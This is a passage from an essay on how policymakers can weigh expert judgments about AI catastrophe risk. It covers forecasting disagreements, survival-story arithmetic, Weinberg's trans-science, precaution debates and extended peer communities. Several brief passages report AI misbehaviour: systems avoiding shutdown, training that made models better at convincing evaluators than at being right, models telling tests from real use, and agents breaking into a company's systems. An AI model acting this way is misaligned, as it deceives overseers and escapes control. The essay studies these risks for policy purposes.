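Even a group with the right people needs a rule for combining their judgments. Suppose the engineer sees a 90 percent chance that a company will lose control of a powerful system, and a 10 percent chance that governments will then fail to regain control. The official puts those chances at 10 percent and 90 percent. Each knows the weaknesses of her own workplace and has more faith in the other's workplace. Multiplying her two estimates, each puts the chance of a lasting loss of control at 9 percent.

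Suppose an outcome depends on two steps, and each of two experts gives a 90 percent chance to the step at her own workplace and 10 percent to the step at the other's. Both then put the chance of the outcome at 9 percent. If they average their figures for each step, they get 50 percent twice, which makes 25 percent. If they defer to whoever knows more about each step, they get 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. That is nine times as high as the figure both believe, even though deferring sounds like the most sensible method. They would do better to talk until both understand why each is so pessimistic about the other's workplace, and then estimate again.

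### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its Persuasion Tournament with a study that tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who reported the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

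Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Most of those answers were due by 2030. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. A future in which billions of people lived under the permanent control of machines wouldn't count, so the study covers only part of question 4.

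The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but often for reasons unrelated to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair, with one person from each group, could expect the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. Several cruxes together might close more of it, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that the researchers didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated, so they can't say how people would respond to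 a combination of answers.

Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. They disagreed about how long it would take to go from powerful AI to AI far beyond human abilities, how often systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only some of these are engineering questions, and no specialist could settle them all.

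The sample was small, with eleven people on each side, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Disagreements in other fields can also persist after opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done so, found that only about 34 percent said either side had changed its beliefs. Another 24 percent reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated.

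The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were of little use for forecasting. A reader of the Institute's summary thought this description was incomplete. The concerned group began its own account of its position with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, but the skeptics left this claim out when they described that position. In the concerned group's view, the skeptics are the ones relying on a long chain of steps.

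### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start with survival. They argue that humanity has four main ways to avoid destruction by AI:

- **Technical plateau.** The science is too hard, so nobody builds a system powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to one.
- **Alignment.** Such systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
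- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that would do it.

They think each story faces a serious difficulty. For example, a ban would need every country to agree, even though they would all like the benefits of advanced AI. Oversight would have to keep working for the few thousand years they consider, so even small risks would add up.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The table gives some examples, with the chance of each story coming true if the ones above it fail.

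| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6% | 22% | 66% |

On every story, the optimist's figure is nine times the pessimist's. Their probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

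Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety science has moved beyond this model because the model treats failures as random. The criticism doesn't apply to the arithmetic in the table, which allows for failures that depend on each other, but anyone filling in the numbers could easily forget that dependence. For instance, a race between companies could at once prevent a ban, rush the work on alignment and weaken oversight.

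Although this method starts from survival, it still multiplies several probabilities to get the chance of destruction. It shares a weakness with Carlsmith's method that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities to anything uncertain, so each extra step tends to lower the result. With twenty steps, someone who never gives a step more than 90 percent can't get a total much above 12 percent, even for an event that is certain to happen.

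Carlsmith tried to check for this by cutting his argument to three steps and giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. He got about 5 percent again, but he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also replied that estimating the conclusion directly can make it easy to overlook how many things have to happen first.

Other reviewers thought the whole approach was biased toward low estimates. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but considered that figure much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asked what it would take for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what it would take to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

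For someone who is very unsure, the choice of steps determines the answer. Suppose the superforecaster gives 50 percent to every step he hears about. With Carlsmith's six steps, he gets a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe. With the four survival stories, he gets 6 percent. But if he is told that six things must all go right for humanity to be safe, he gets a 1.6 percent chance of safety and a 98 percent chance of catastrophe.

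The committee should still ask for steps, because people also make mistakes when they judge a detailed story all at once. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A vivid account of machines taking over could mislead a committee in the same way. It would be safer to ask each expert for the steps to catastrophe and, separately, for the steps to safety. If the expert's probabilities for the two outcomes add up to much more or less than 100 percent, the expert doesn't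 yet have a settled estimate.

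## Questions that science can state but cannot answer

The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), thought that many public disputes depended on *trans-scientific* questions, which are questions of fact that people can state in scientific terms but science cannot answer. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question like this. An expert's probabilities for catastrophe and for safety can add up to 100 percent even if the expert has almost no evidence for either.

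### Eight billion mice

Weinberg's first example is the genetic effect of weak radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate at which mice develop new mutations. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, would raise the rate by half a percent. Standard-setting bodies accepted a yearly dose of roughly that size for groups of people, so it mattered whether this increase was real. Weinberg reported that testing it directly at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice.

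Weinberg gave only the result, but a simple calculation reproduces it. Suppose one mouse in 18,500 has a new mutation of the kind the researchers count, even without radiation. Then about 216,000 of 4 billion unexposed mice would have one, and about 1,080 more would in a group of 4 billion exposed mice. The gap between two groups of that size varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 660, so a gap of 1,080 is 1.64 standard deviations, just enough for 95 percent confidence. For 60 percent confidence, a quarter of a standard deviation is enough, and his figure is 195 million mice.

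Researchers could instead measure the effect at high doses and extrapolate to low ones, but they would have to know how the effect changes with dose. Some indirect evidence suggested that it grows with the square of the dose. In that case, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by 0.0025 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Weinberg added that no experiment of any size could prove a dose completely harmless.

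His second example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers traced how one component's failure could lead to another and estimated the probability at around 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the figure directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, if the figure was right, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no accident.

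Science could still answer part of the question. Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a certain type of reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the plant had further protection. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together.

Weinberg also found trans-scientific elements in engineering. An engineer has a deadline and a budget, so she often decides before all the data are in. If she doesn't know how a new alloy will behave under load, she makes the part stronger than it probably needs to be. She can build and test a full-size jet engine, but she can't do the same for a project as large as the Aswan Dam. Similarly, an AI company can test a finished model before releasing it, but it can't first try out the release on a separate economy.

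Weinberg thought much of social science was trans-scientific too, though economics might be an exception. Unlike hydrogen atoms, people differ from one another, so social scientists can usually predict only how large groups behave on average. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to judge what one man, Nikita Khrushchev, would do. The answer to Question 4, on extinction and loss of control, may likewise depend on what the heads of a few companies and governments do in a single week.

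Weinberg also included questions of value, such as which branch of science deserves more money. These don't fit his definition, because they aren't questions of fact.

### Saying where science ends

Weinberg thought scientists could answer a trans-scientific question no more definitely than lawyers or politicians could. He thought their most important job was to say where science ends, and he complained that they often wouldn't. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither the two scientists who raised the alarm nor the many who opposed them would say that the question was unresolvable.

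He wanted scientists to first settle everything science could settle, and the rest to go to an open hearing where opponents question each other, like the hearings that American boards held before licensing a reactor. He illustrated this with plans for a supersonic airliner. Scientists had already established that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of the plane's exhaust on the ozone layer was partly unknown, so a hearing might help. Whether the plane was worth building was a political question.

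Hearings have weaknesses, some of which Weinberg acknowledged. Lawyers' questions can show whether a witness is honest, but not whether she is competent. Weinberg thought honesty mattered at least as much as competence when the facts could not settle a question. The law professor Harold Green had argued that people who opposed a reactor usually knew less than the company that wanted to build it. The same is likely in AI, since a company can keep its test results private. Weinberg also noticed that an unlikely accident starts to sound plausible when people discuss it at length. He favored public debate anyway, and thought it had probably helped make American reactors safer than Soviet ones, which until recently had lacked containment shells. Funtowicz and Ravetz later argued in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* that the public should have a larger part in judging the evidence itself.

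A committee could hold such a hearing with the two alignment researchers who disagree about the probability of extinction. It would learn which steps in their arguments rest on experiments and which rest on analogy, but not whose estimate is right.

Sometimes engineers can make a trans-scientific question matter less by changing the technology. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation the original rules allowed, so regulators could lower the limit without first finding out the effects of the old dose. Similarly, a company that can't tell whether its model would misuse internet access could withhold that access.

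### Unanswerable in principle or only for now

Harvey Brooks found Weinberg's idea useful but thought it grouped questions that science can never answer with those it can't answer yet because scientists don't know enough. He separated the two in a letter, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, to the journal *Minerva*.

The mouse question turned out to be closer to the second kind. Geneticists can now read a mouse's whole genome and find roughly 25 new mutations in each animal, instead of one in every 18,500 animals. At that rate, about 17,000 mice would supply as many mutations as Weinberg's 8 billion. The experiment is no longer absurd, though it would still be expensive, and researchers would still have to work out what its result meant for people. Analysts can also now use reactors' operating record since 1972 to check estimates of the probability of severe core damage, though not estimates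 as low as 1 in 10 million.

The distinction matters to a committee deciding what to pay for. Research may help with a question that is unanswerable only for now, and there may be a case for waiting. But if nobody can answer the question before the event, the committee won't have an answer until the event happens.

### Who draws the line

Jasanoff's objection to Collins and Evans, that deciding which questions are technical is partly political, applies to Weinberg's line too. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, described how American regulators make rules about health and the environment. The process exposes the weak points in scientific claims, and the regulator must then build a plausible scientific case for the final decision. In this process, whether people call a question "science," "policy" or "trans-science" affects who gets to answer it. Gieryn (1983)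 had already coined the term *boundary-work* for scientists' habit of describing science in whatever way best supports their claim to authority or money.

Weinberg had spent much of his career developing reactors. His argument that science could not determine the harm from low doses of radiation weakened the critics' case, but it also meant that the industry could not rightly claim science had shown those doses to be safe.

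People draw similar lines between scientific and other questions about AI. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs several public figures' arguments step by step, the technology investor Marc Andreessen holds that claims about AI destroying humanity have no testable hypotheses and are therefore religious speculation, not science. But the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is testable, because it will be proven false if anyone is alive in 2101, though nobody could live to see the opposite claim refuted. And a danger can be real even if science can't measure it, as the danger from weak radiation might have been in 1972. A company can also use the line to keep decisions with its own staff, by persuading a minister that the safety of its model is a purely technical matter.

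The distinction is still useful despite Jasanoff's objection, because the number of mice an experiment needs doesn't depend on who benefits from it. But a committee should ask who put each question in its category, and why. Jasanoff later suggested in *Technologies of Humility* that when governments face the unknown, they could also examine how people have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what they can learn as they go.

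### Sorting the test questions

Only question 1 fits neatly into one category, so the table splits the other three into parts.

| Part of a question | Status |
|---|---|
| 2. Which tasks machines can do today, and at what cost | Answerable now |
| 3. Unintended goals, in models a laboratory can train now | Answerable now, as far as the tests are good enough |
| 1. A named benchmark by next year | Answerable within a year |
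| 2. When machines will do every job | Answerable later, with more evidence as fewer jobs remain |
| 3. Unintended goals, in far more capable systems | Unanswerable until somebody builds one, and perhaps even then |
| 4. The probability of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | Unanswerable before the event |
| 2. Whether a machine nurse is "better" | Partly a question of values |
| 4. What counts as loss of control | Partly a question of values |

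*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control." A dictator using AI to rule everyone else permanently wouldn't count, because somebody would still be in control. Suppose instead that people could switch off the machines that run their farms and hospitals, but millions would die if they did. Whether those people have lost control depends partly on how much freedom of choice they ought to have, and an engineer has no special authority on that. Nobody could ever observe that a loss of control was permanent, either, only that it had lasted so far.

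Question 3 is partly open to experiment, and in some experiments training has produced something its designers didn't want. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers.

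Such experiments leave researchers with a version of Weinberg's difficulty. Radiation scientists had to estimate the effects of small doses from measurements of large ones, and alignment researchers have to estimate the behavior of larger systems from measurements of small ones. Bengio and colleagues say there isn't enough evidence to determine reliably whether and how the tendencies of today's systems would carry over to a loss of control. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, a problem that radiation experiments on mice did not have.

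Question 4 resembles Weinberg's example of a reactor accident but is harder to answer. Reactor engineers had failure statistics for most of the parts, but nobody has these for the steps by which people might lose control of AI. Reactor accidents can also happen more than once, so each one improves the next estimate, while an extinction would leave nobody to make another. Experts agreed that a reactor catastrophe was very unlikely, but they don't agree about an AI catastrophe, so calling it "rare" means only that it can happen at most once.

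On question 4, scientists are still authorities on the parts that science can answer, such as which training methods reward convincing falsehoods. When the alignment researcher adds that the chance of catastrophe is 70 percent, the committee should treat this as a well-informed person's opinion.

### Acting on a probability nobody can justify

Governments sometimes have to make decisions about AI before they know the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not impose heavy burdens on people because of a probability that nobody can justify. This objection is separate from their argument that no score can show who is good at estimating extinction risk.

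Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish private bets from public power. Someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can take the odds or leave them. A government that restricts AI gives people no such choice. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." Officials who act on a forecast must therefore be able to explain its probability to the public, and they can do so only if the forecaster has explained it to them. This matters most when a policy hurts some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing models that anyone can download would hurt the companies and users who rely on them, to prevent something that might never happen.

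A strict version of this principle would rule out a lot, including past limits on radiation doses from nuclear plants. Regulators set those limits although nobody could show that the permitted doses did any harm, and plant owners bore the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the regulators extrapolated from real measurements and that critics could examine their work, but this is a difference of degree.

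The usual reply is that declining to act also rests on an unstated probability. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, says rough estimates are unavoidable whenever "'doing nothing' is simply one option amongst others." Suppose a rule would cost as much as a government normally spends to save 1,000 lives, and would halve the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people. On a simple count of expected lives, rejecting the rule makes sense only if that chance is below 1 in 4 million. A minister may reject the rule without ever considering that figure, but by this count the decision is hard to defend if the true chance is higher.

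Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Without large statistical trials to draw on, NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per launch, and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgment was far more accurate. But as Price acknowledges, those engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, and nobody has that kind of connection to a superintelligent system.

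Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution, while Price puts it on those who want to disregard the danger. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Which comparison fits depends on which mistake would be worse, a needless restriction or a missed catastrophe. Price's argument is stronger if the catastrophe is at all likely. When critics object that his principle would let any wild claim stop any project, he answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, say nobody can justify those probabilities.

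His standard of safety also can't be verified. He takes commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Weinberg thought nobody could verify that same level of risk for a reactor. If a government required proof that AI met the standard, it would in effect be banning AI, because no developer could ever supply that proof. The standard is much easier to accept as a reason to investigate the danger.

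Narayanan and Kapoor can also argue that inaction doesn't always rest on a probability. A court can acquit someone because the prosecution hasn't proved its case, without claiming that he is probably innocent. A government could likewise decline to restrict AI because nobody has met the required standard of proof. However, courts chose their standard because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, so choosing a standard still depends on comparing the two mistakes.

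They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A rule that companies must report serious incidents might qualify, since it is fairly cheap and would also help with ordinary failures. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also do good if the risk is high, which is a harder test for cheap measures to pass. Another pointed out that lawmakers need to know how much a law would *change* the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show.

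### How an official assessment describes the unknown

Bengio and colleagues, writing for governments in this position, say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma," because acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. More than 100 people contributed to the report, including Hinton, Narayanan, who advised on the text, and Kapoor, who helped write it. They may have found it easier to work together because the report recommends no specific policies and doesn't claim to represent every contributor's views.

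On loss of control, the report tells policymakers to prepare for "a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain." Experts' views on the likelihood vary widely, according to the report as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report states more firmly that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk. That claim should be dated, because the evidence behind it was published before December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

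Bengio and colleagues say that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Whether it will is most of question 2, so an economist's wage forecast may depend on an answer that she has assumed rather than worked out.

The report groups the unknowns about loss of control under the heading "evidence gaps," but Brooks's distinction shows that research cannot fill them all. One gap is the lack of detailed accounts of how control might be lost, and researchers can work on that now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its topics. Another gap is how the tendencies of today's systems will carry over to future ones, which researchers cannot fully answer until those systems exist. A third is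 how likely a model must be to undermine control before governments should make safeguards mandatory. Evidence can help show how likely a model is to do so, but someone still has to decide what level of risk is too high.

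## Post-normal science and the extended peer community

Weinberg wanted scientists to settle what they could before a public hearing took up the rest, but Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted people outside science to help judge the scientific evidence too, at least for some problems. In 1993 they drew a diagram to show which ones. They thought most of Weinberg's examples were too close to ordinary research. Nobody could afford an experiment with eight billion mice, but everyone knew how it would be done and what result would count. With a problem such as rising seas, people also disagree about what to save and what to give up.

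### Two axes and three zones

One axis of the diagram is *system uncertainty*, which is high when people poorly understand the whole situation they have to manage, not just a single fact about it. The other is *decision stakes*, which include all the costs, benefits and values that a decision affects. Three zones spread outward from the corner where both are low.

*Applied science* is nearest the corner and covers problems where standard methods can handle the uncertainty, as when the engineer uses a fitted curve to estimate the loss of her next model. *Professional consultancy* comes next and covers cases that require judgment because each isn't quite like any other. A patient can ask for a second opinion without accusing the first doctor of incompetence. Funtowicz and Ravetz likewise think it unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to produce the same analysis of a complicated plant.

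The outermost zone is *post-normal science*, where uncertainty, stakes, or both are high. The name refers to the historian Thomas Kuhn's term "normal science," meaning routine puzzle-solving within a settled framework. In a post-normal problem, "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent." Such a problem usually still includes some applied science, such as measuring the sea level correctly.

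The test questions might go on the diagram like this:

| Question | System uncertainty | Decision stakes | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A named benchmark by next year | Fairly low | Low, unless a law or a large investment depends on the score | Applied science |
| 3. Unintended goals, in models a laboratory can train now | Moderate | Moderate | Professional consultancy |
| 2. Every job done better and more cheaply | High | High | Post-normal science |
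| 3. Unintended goals, in far more capable systems | High | High | Post-normal science |
| 4. Extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | Close to ignorance | As high as they can be | Post-normal science |

Question 4 clearly has the first three marks, but whether it is urgent depends on when dangerous systems will arrive, which is also in dispute. If they won't exist until 2090, the committee can wait for better evidence.

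Collins and Evans report two criticisms that the sociologist Steven Yearley made of the diagram. The first is that cosmology is very uncertain but no public decision depends on it, so it is hard to see why cosmologists would need outsiders to check their work. The second is that people can disagree over which zone a problem belongs in. An AI company that calls question 3 a matter of routine testing gives itself a reason to keep outsiders away from it.

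### Evidence that is good enough for a decision

In the third zone, nobody can find out whether an answer is true before the decision is due. Funtowicz and Ravetz therefore judge evidence by its quality, meaning whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. In a talk summarized by the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC, 2025), Funtowicz called this standard "fitness for purpose". Carlsmith's central estimate, which varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, may be good enough to justify funding research on AI risk, but an insurer could not use it to set a price.

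*The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016) describes the change as a move from "speaking truth to power" to "working deliberatively within imperfections." Some critics see this as relativism, the idea that every opinion is as good as any other. In *Post-Normal Science*, Kovacic and Funtowicz reply that they don't deny that truth exists. They say complicated problems need several perspectives because no single discipline can describe the whole problem.

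The group that judges quality also changes. In pure research, other specialists judge the work. In applied research, users judge it too, because they can tell whether a product works without understanding the research behind it. A professional's clients also judge her work. Funtowicz and Ravetz see the next step as the *extended peer community*, which consists of the specialists, people from other disciplines and the people the decision affects. According to *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), its members help define the problem as well as check the answers.

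The new members bring what Funtowicz and Ravetz call *extended facts*, such as anecdotes, informal surveys and official information that someone has published unofficially. Their best example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne disease that was unknown until local residents noticed a pattern in some vague symptoms. On question 2, a translators' association could similarly count the machine errors its members correct each week. The members would have a stake in the result, but so do the companies that publish benchmark scores.

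### Two estimates of 3 percent

Funtowicz and Ravetz also invented NUSAP, a notation for showing how good a number is. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Two estimates discussed earlier show why it is useful. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In February 2025 NASA gave about the same chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth.

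| Part | Extinction from AI | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 3 | 3 |
| Unit | Percent chance by 2100, as judged in 2022 | Percent chance in 2032, as calculated in February 2025 |
| Spread | Middle half of the experts: 0.25 to 12 | Highest NASA and European Space Agency figures: 3.1 and 2.8 |
| Assessment | Possibly pessimistic, since many of the experts had ties to a movement that worries about AI | Likely to change within days as new observations arrive |
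| Pedigree | The median of individual judgments, with no agreed theory behind them | A calculation from telescope observations and the laws of gravity |

Funtowicz explains that people express a number's pedigree with a matrix. Each column covers one aspect of how somebody produced the number and ranks the ways of doing it. A 1990 version for research used scores from 0 to 4. Experimental data scored 4 and educated guesses scored 1, while a field with competing schools scored 2 for agreement among colleagues. The extinction estimate would score 1 for data and probably 2 for agreement. The asteroid estimate would score at least 3 for each.

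If a newspaper printed the two estimates in the same sentence without the notation, its readers would have no reason to trust one more than the other. The notation would give them a reason, but it doesn't help anyone find a better number. Filling it in also takes judgment, and the alignment researcher who puts the risk at 70 percent would certainly not write "possibly pessimistic" next to a 3. In a comment on Funtowicz's guide, David Wojick objects that the degree of uncertainty is often what the two sides of a policy dispute are arguing about.

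*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes a point similar to the idea of pedigree, but doesn't use the post-normal framework. It treats uncertainty about an AI model's consequences as real, but holds that any description of the risk depends on the circumstances in which people produced it.

### Proposals for AI

Maciej Kuziemski, a policy researcher, applied the idea to AI in 2018, in an article that Gulf Times reprinted as *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*. He noted that predictions of worldwide job losses in 19 major studies ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. Because policymakers couldn't wait for science to narrow that range, he recommended the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to protect health or the environment. He wanted developers to carry more of the burden, for example by having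 to explain how their algorithms reach decisions. He also hoped the principle would give weaker groups more influence in debates that companies dominated.

The precautionary principle doesn't require an extended peer community, because a closed committee of engineers could apply it too. It also gives little guidance when proceeding and delaying are both dangerous. If AI would speed up medical research, delaying AI could also lead to deaths.

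McQuillan (2023), in *Written evidence submitted by The Department of Computing, Goldsmiths, University of London*, proposed something closer to the original idea. He told a House of Lords committee that regulation of large language models should require an extended peer community, including groups previously left out of such discussions. Local "councils on AI" would support the regulators. But in the same document he said it was certain that these models wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, and he called the dangers of rogue systems fake. A council that started from those assumptions, or from the assumption that AI would probably kill everyone, would have answered question 4 before its members discussed it.

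### What citizens' panels have done

In 2019, researchers at the University of Manchester and Britain's data protection regulator held two citizens' juries on AI, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and then compared three imaginary AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. The jurors voted on which system they would prefer for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants and dealing with minor offenders. In the two medical cases, they favored accuracy over explanations. In the other two, they thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy.

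Thirty-six people are too few to represent the country, but five days of evidence and discussion made their opinions better informed than most answers to a poll. The task also suited them, because they only had to decide how much accuracy was worth, and AI developers have no special authority on that question. The organizers had told them how accurate each system was, so they didn't have to judge whether those figures were right.

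In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents whether local universities should be allowed to combine DNA from different organisms, when nobody knew whether this might create a dangerous microbe. The residents heard from supporters and opponents, then recommended allowing the research under conditions much like the national guidelines. Collins and Evans report that participants widely considered the exercise a success. Because the residents mostly agreed with the existing guidelines, the case is weak evidence that they saw something the experts had missed, but better evidence that a panel can make a disputed decision easier to accept.

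### Where the extension stops

Once people without scientific training help judge evidence, somebody has to decide which people. Collins and Evans call this the *problem of extension*. They complain that post-normal science treats different kinds of knowledge as interchangeable and gives no clear rule for who belongs in the extended peer community. Funtowicz and Ravetz would include everyone with a stake in the issue. That might be a few thousand people for a polluted river, but for question 4 it is everyone alive, so the criterion doesn't help an organizer choose 30 people for a panel.

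Collins and Evans would keep the technical part of the decision for people with relevant experience. They also quote Arie Rip, who studies how societies assess new technologies. He thinks people earn a place in a technical controversy by making specific claims about the issues, and don't have a right to one simply as citizens.

Funtowicz and Ravetz partly anticipated the objection in 1993. They admitted that some participants would treat scientists as hired guns or ignore any evidence against their own side, and asked whether such people belonged. They answered that ordinary science has always had members like this and has maintained its quality through a shared commitment to integrity. An extended community would need a similar commitment. They also said they weren't challenging qualified scientists' expertise on their own subjects.

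This gives an organizer a reason to remove someone who won't listen to evidence, but not a way to choose whom to invite. Collins and Evans's rule is more useful for that. On another point, Funtowicz and Ravetz have a good reply, which is that people can't realistically separate facts from values in the third zone. What counts as losing control of AI, for example, is partly a question of values. The organizer could still ask each candidate which part of the question she knows something about, even if some parts mix facts and values.

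### Local knowledge of something nobody has built

The Cumbrian sheep farmers had decades of experience on their hills, but nobody has experience with a superintelligent machine. Local people may still know a lot about the place where a new AI system will be used. Collins and Evans describe a dispute over the herbicide 2,4,5-T, which British scientific advisers had declared safe as long as workers took the right precautions. Farm workers replied that their working conditions made those precautions impossible, which they could see without knowing more chemistry than the advisers.

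Suppose an AI company says that its planned system for hospitals will be safe because a nurse will check every instruction it gives. Nurses can say now whether anyone on a night shift would have time. People who run a power grid know which parts they could still operate by hand if they had to shut down the software. This has some bearing on question 4, because people are more likely to lose control of a system they depend on too much to switch off.

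Collins and Evans could fairly answer that the nurses and grid operators are experts without the usual certificates, so the committee doesn't need a new kind of science to justify inviting them. What the nurses and operators know also becomes less useful the more a system changes their workplaces. If machines replace the nurses, what today's nurses know about night shifts may no longer matter. And knowing a hospital well doesn't show what goals a future machine will have, which is the part of question 4 that people most need help with.

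### Who ends up in the room

Even supporters of extended peer communities warn that powerful interests may take over the discussion. In 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 people to write ethical guidelines for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, complained that the group had only four ethicists and that industry dominated it. He had helped draw up a list of "red lines," uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the phrase was removed from the final text after other members objected.

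Collins and Evans mention Dutch and Austrian conferences on nuclear power where supporters of the industry were so dominant that the public they hoped to persuade stayed away. An AI company can send paid staff to every meeting, while a nurse may have to give up a day's wages. Paying participants and choosing them by lottery would help, but whoever wrote the briefing papers could still influence the discussion.

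Leaving the subject to specialists has a similar problem. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the study of existential risk rests largely on the values of a small group. Much of the best-known work assumes that people should create as much happiness as possible, that future lives count as much as present ones, and that it would be good for humans to develop into something beyond human. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund a disproportionate share of the research.

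These values can affect the estimates. One of Bostrom's definitions of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that, on this definition, another billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who would be happy with that future could agree with Bostrom about what will happen and still give a much lower probability of catastrophe.

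Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of extinction from the question of how bad it would be, and bringing a wider range of people into the field. They acknowledge that an unusual view isn't wrong just because it is unusual. Some of their evidence is indirect. They cite a 2007 survey in which 90 percent of a transhumanist association's members were men. The survey is weak evidence about who studies AI risk today, but their argument about definitions doesn't depend on it.

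### More accurate judgments and more acceptable decisions

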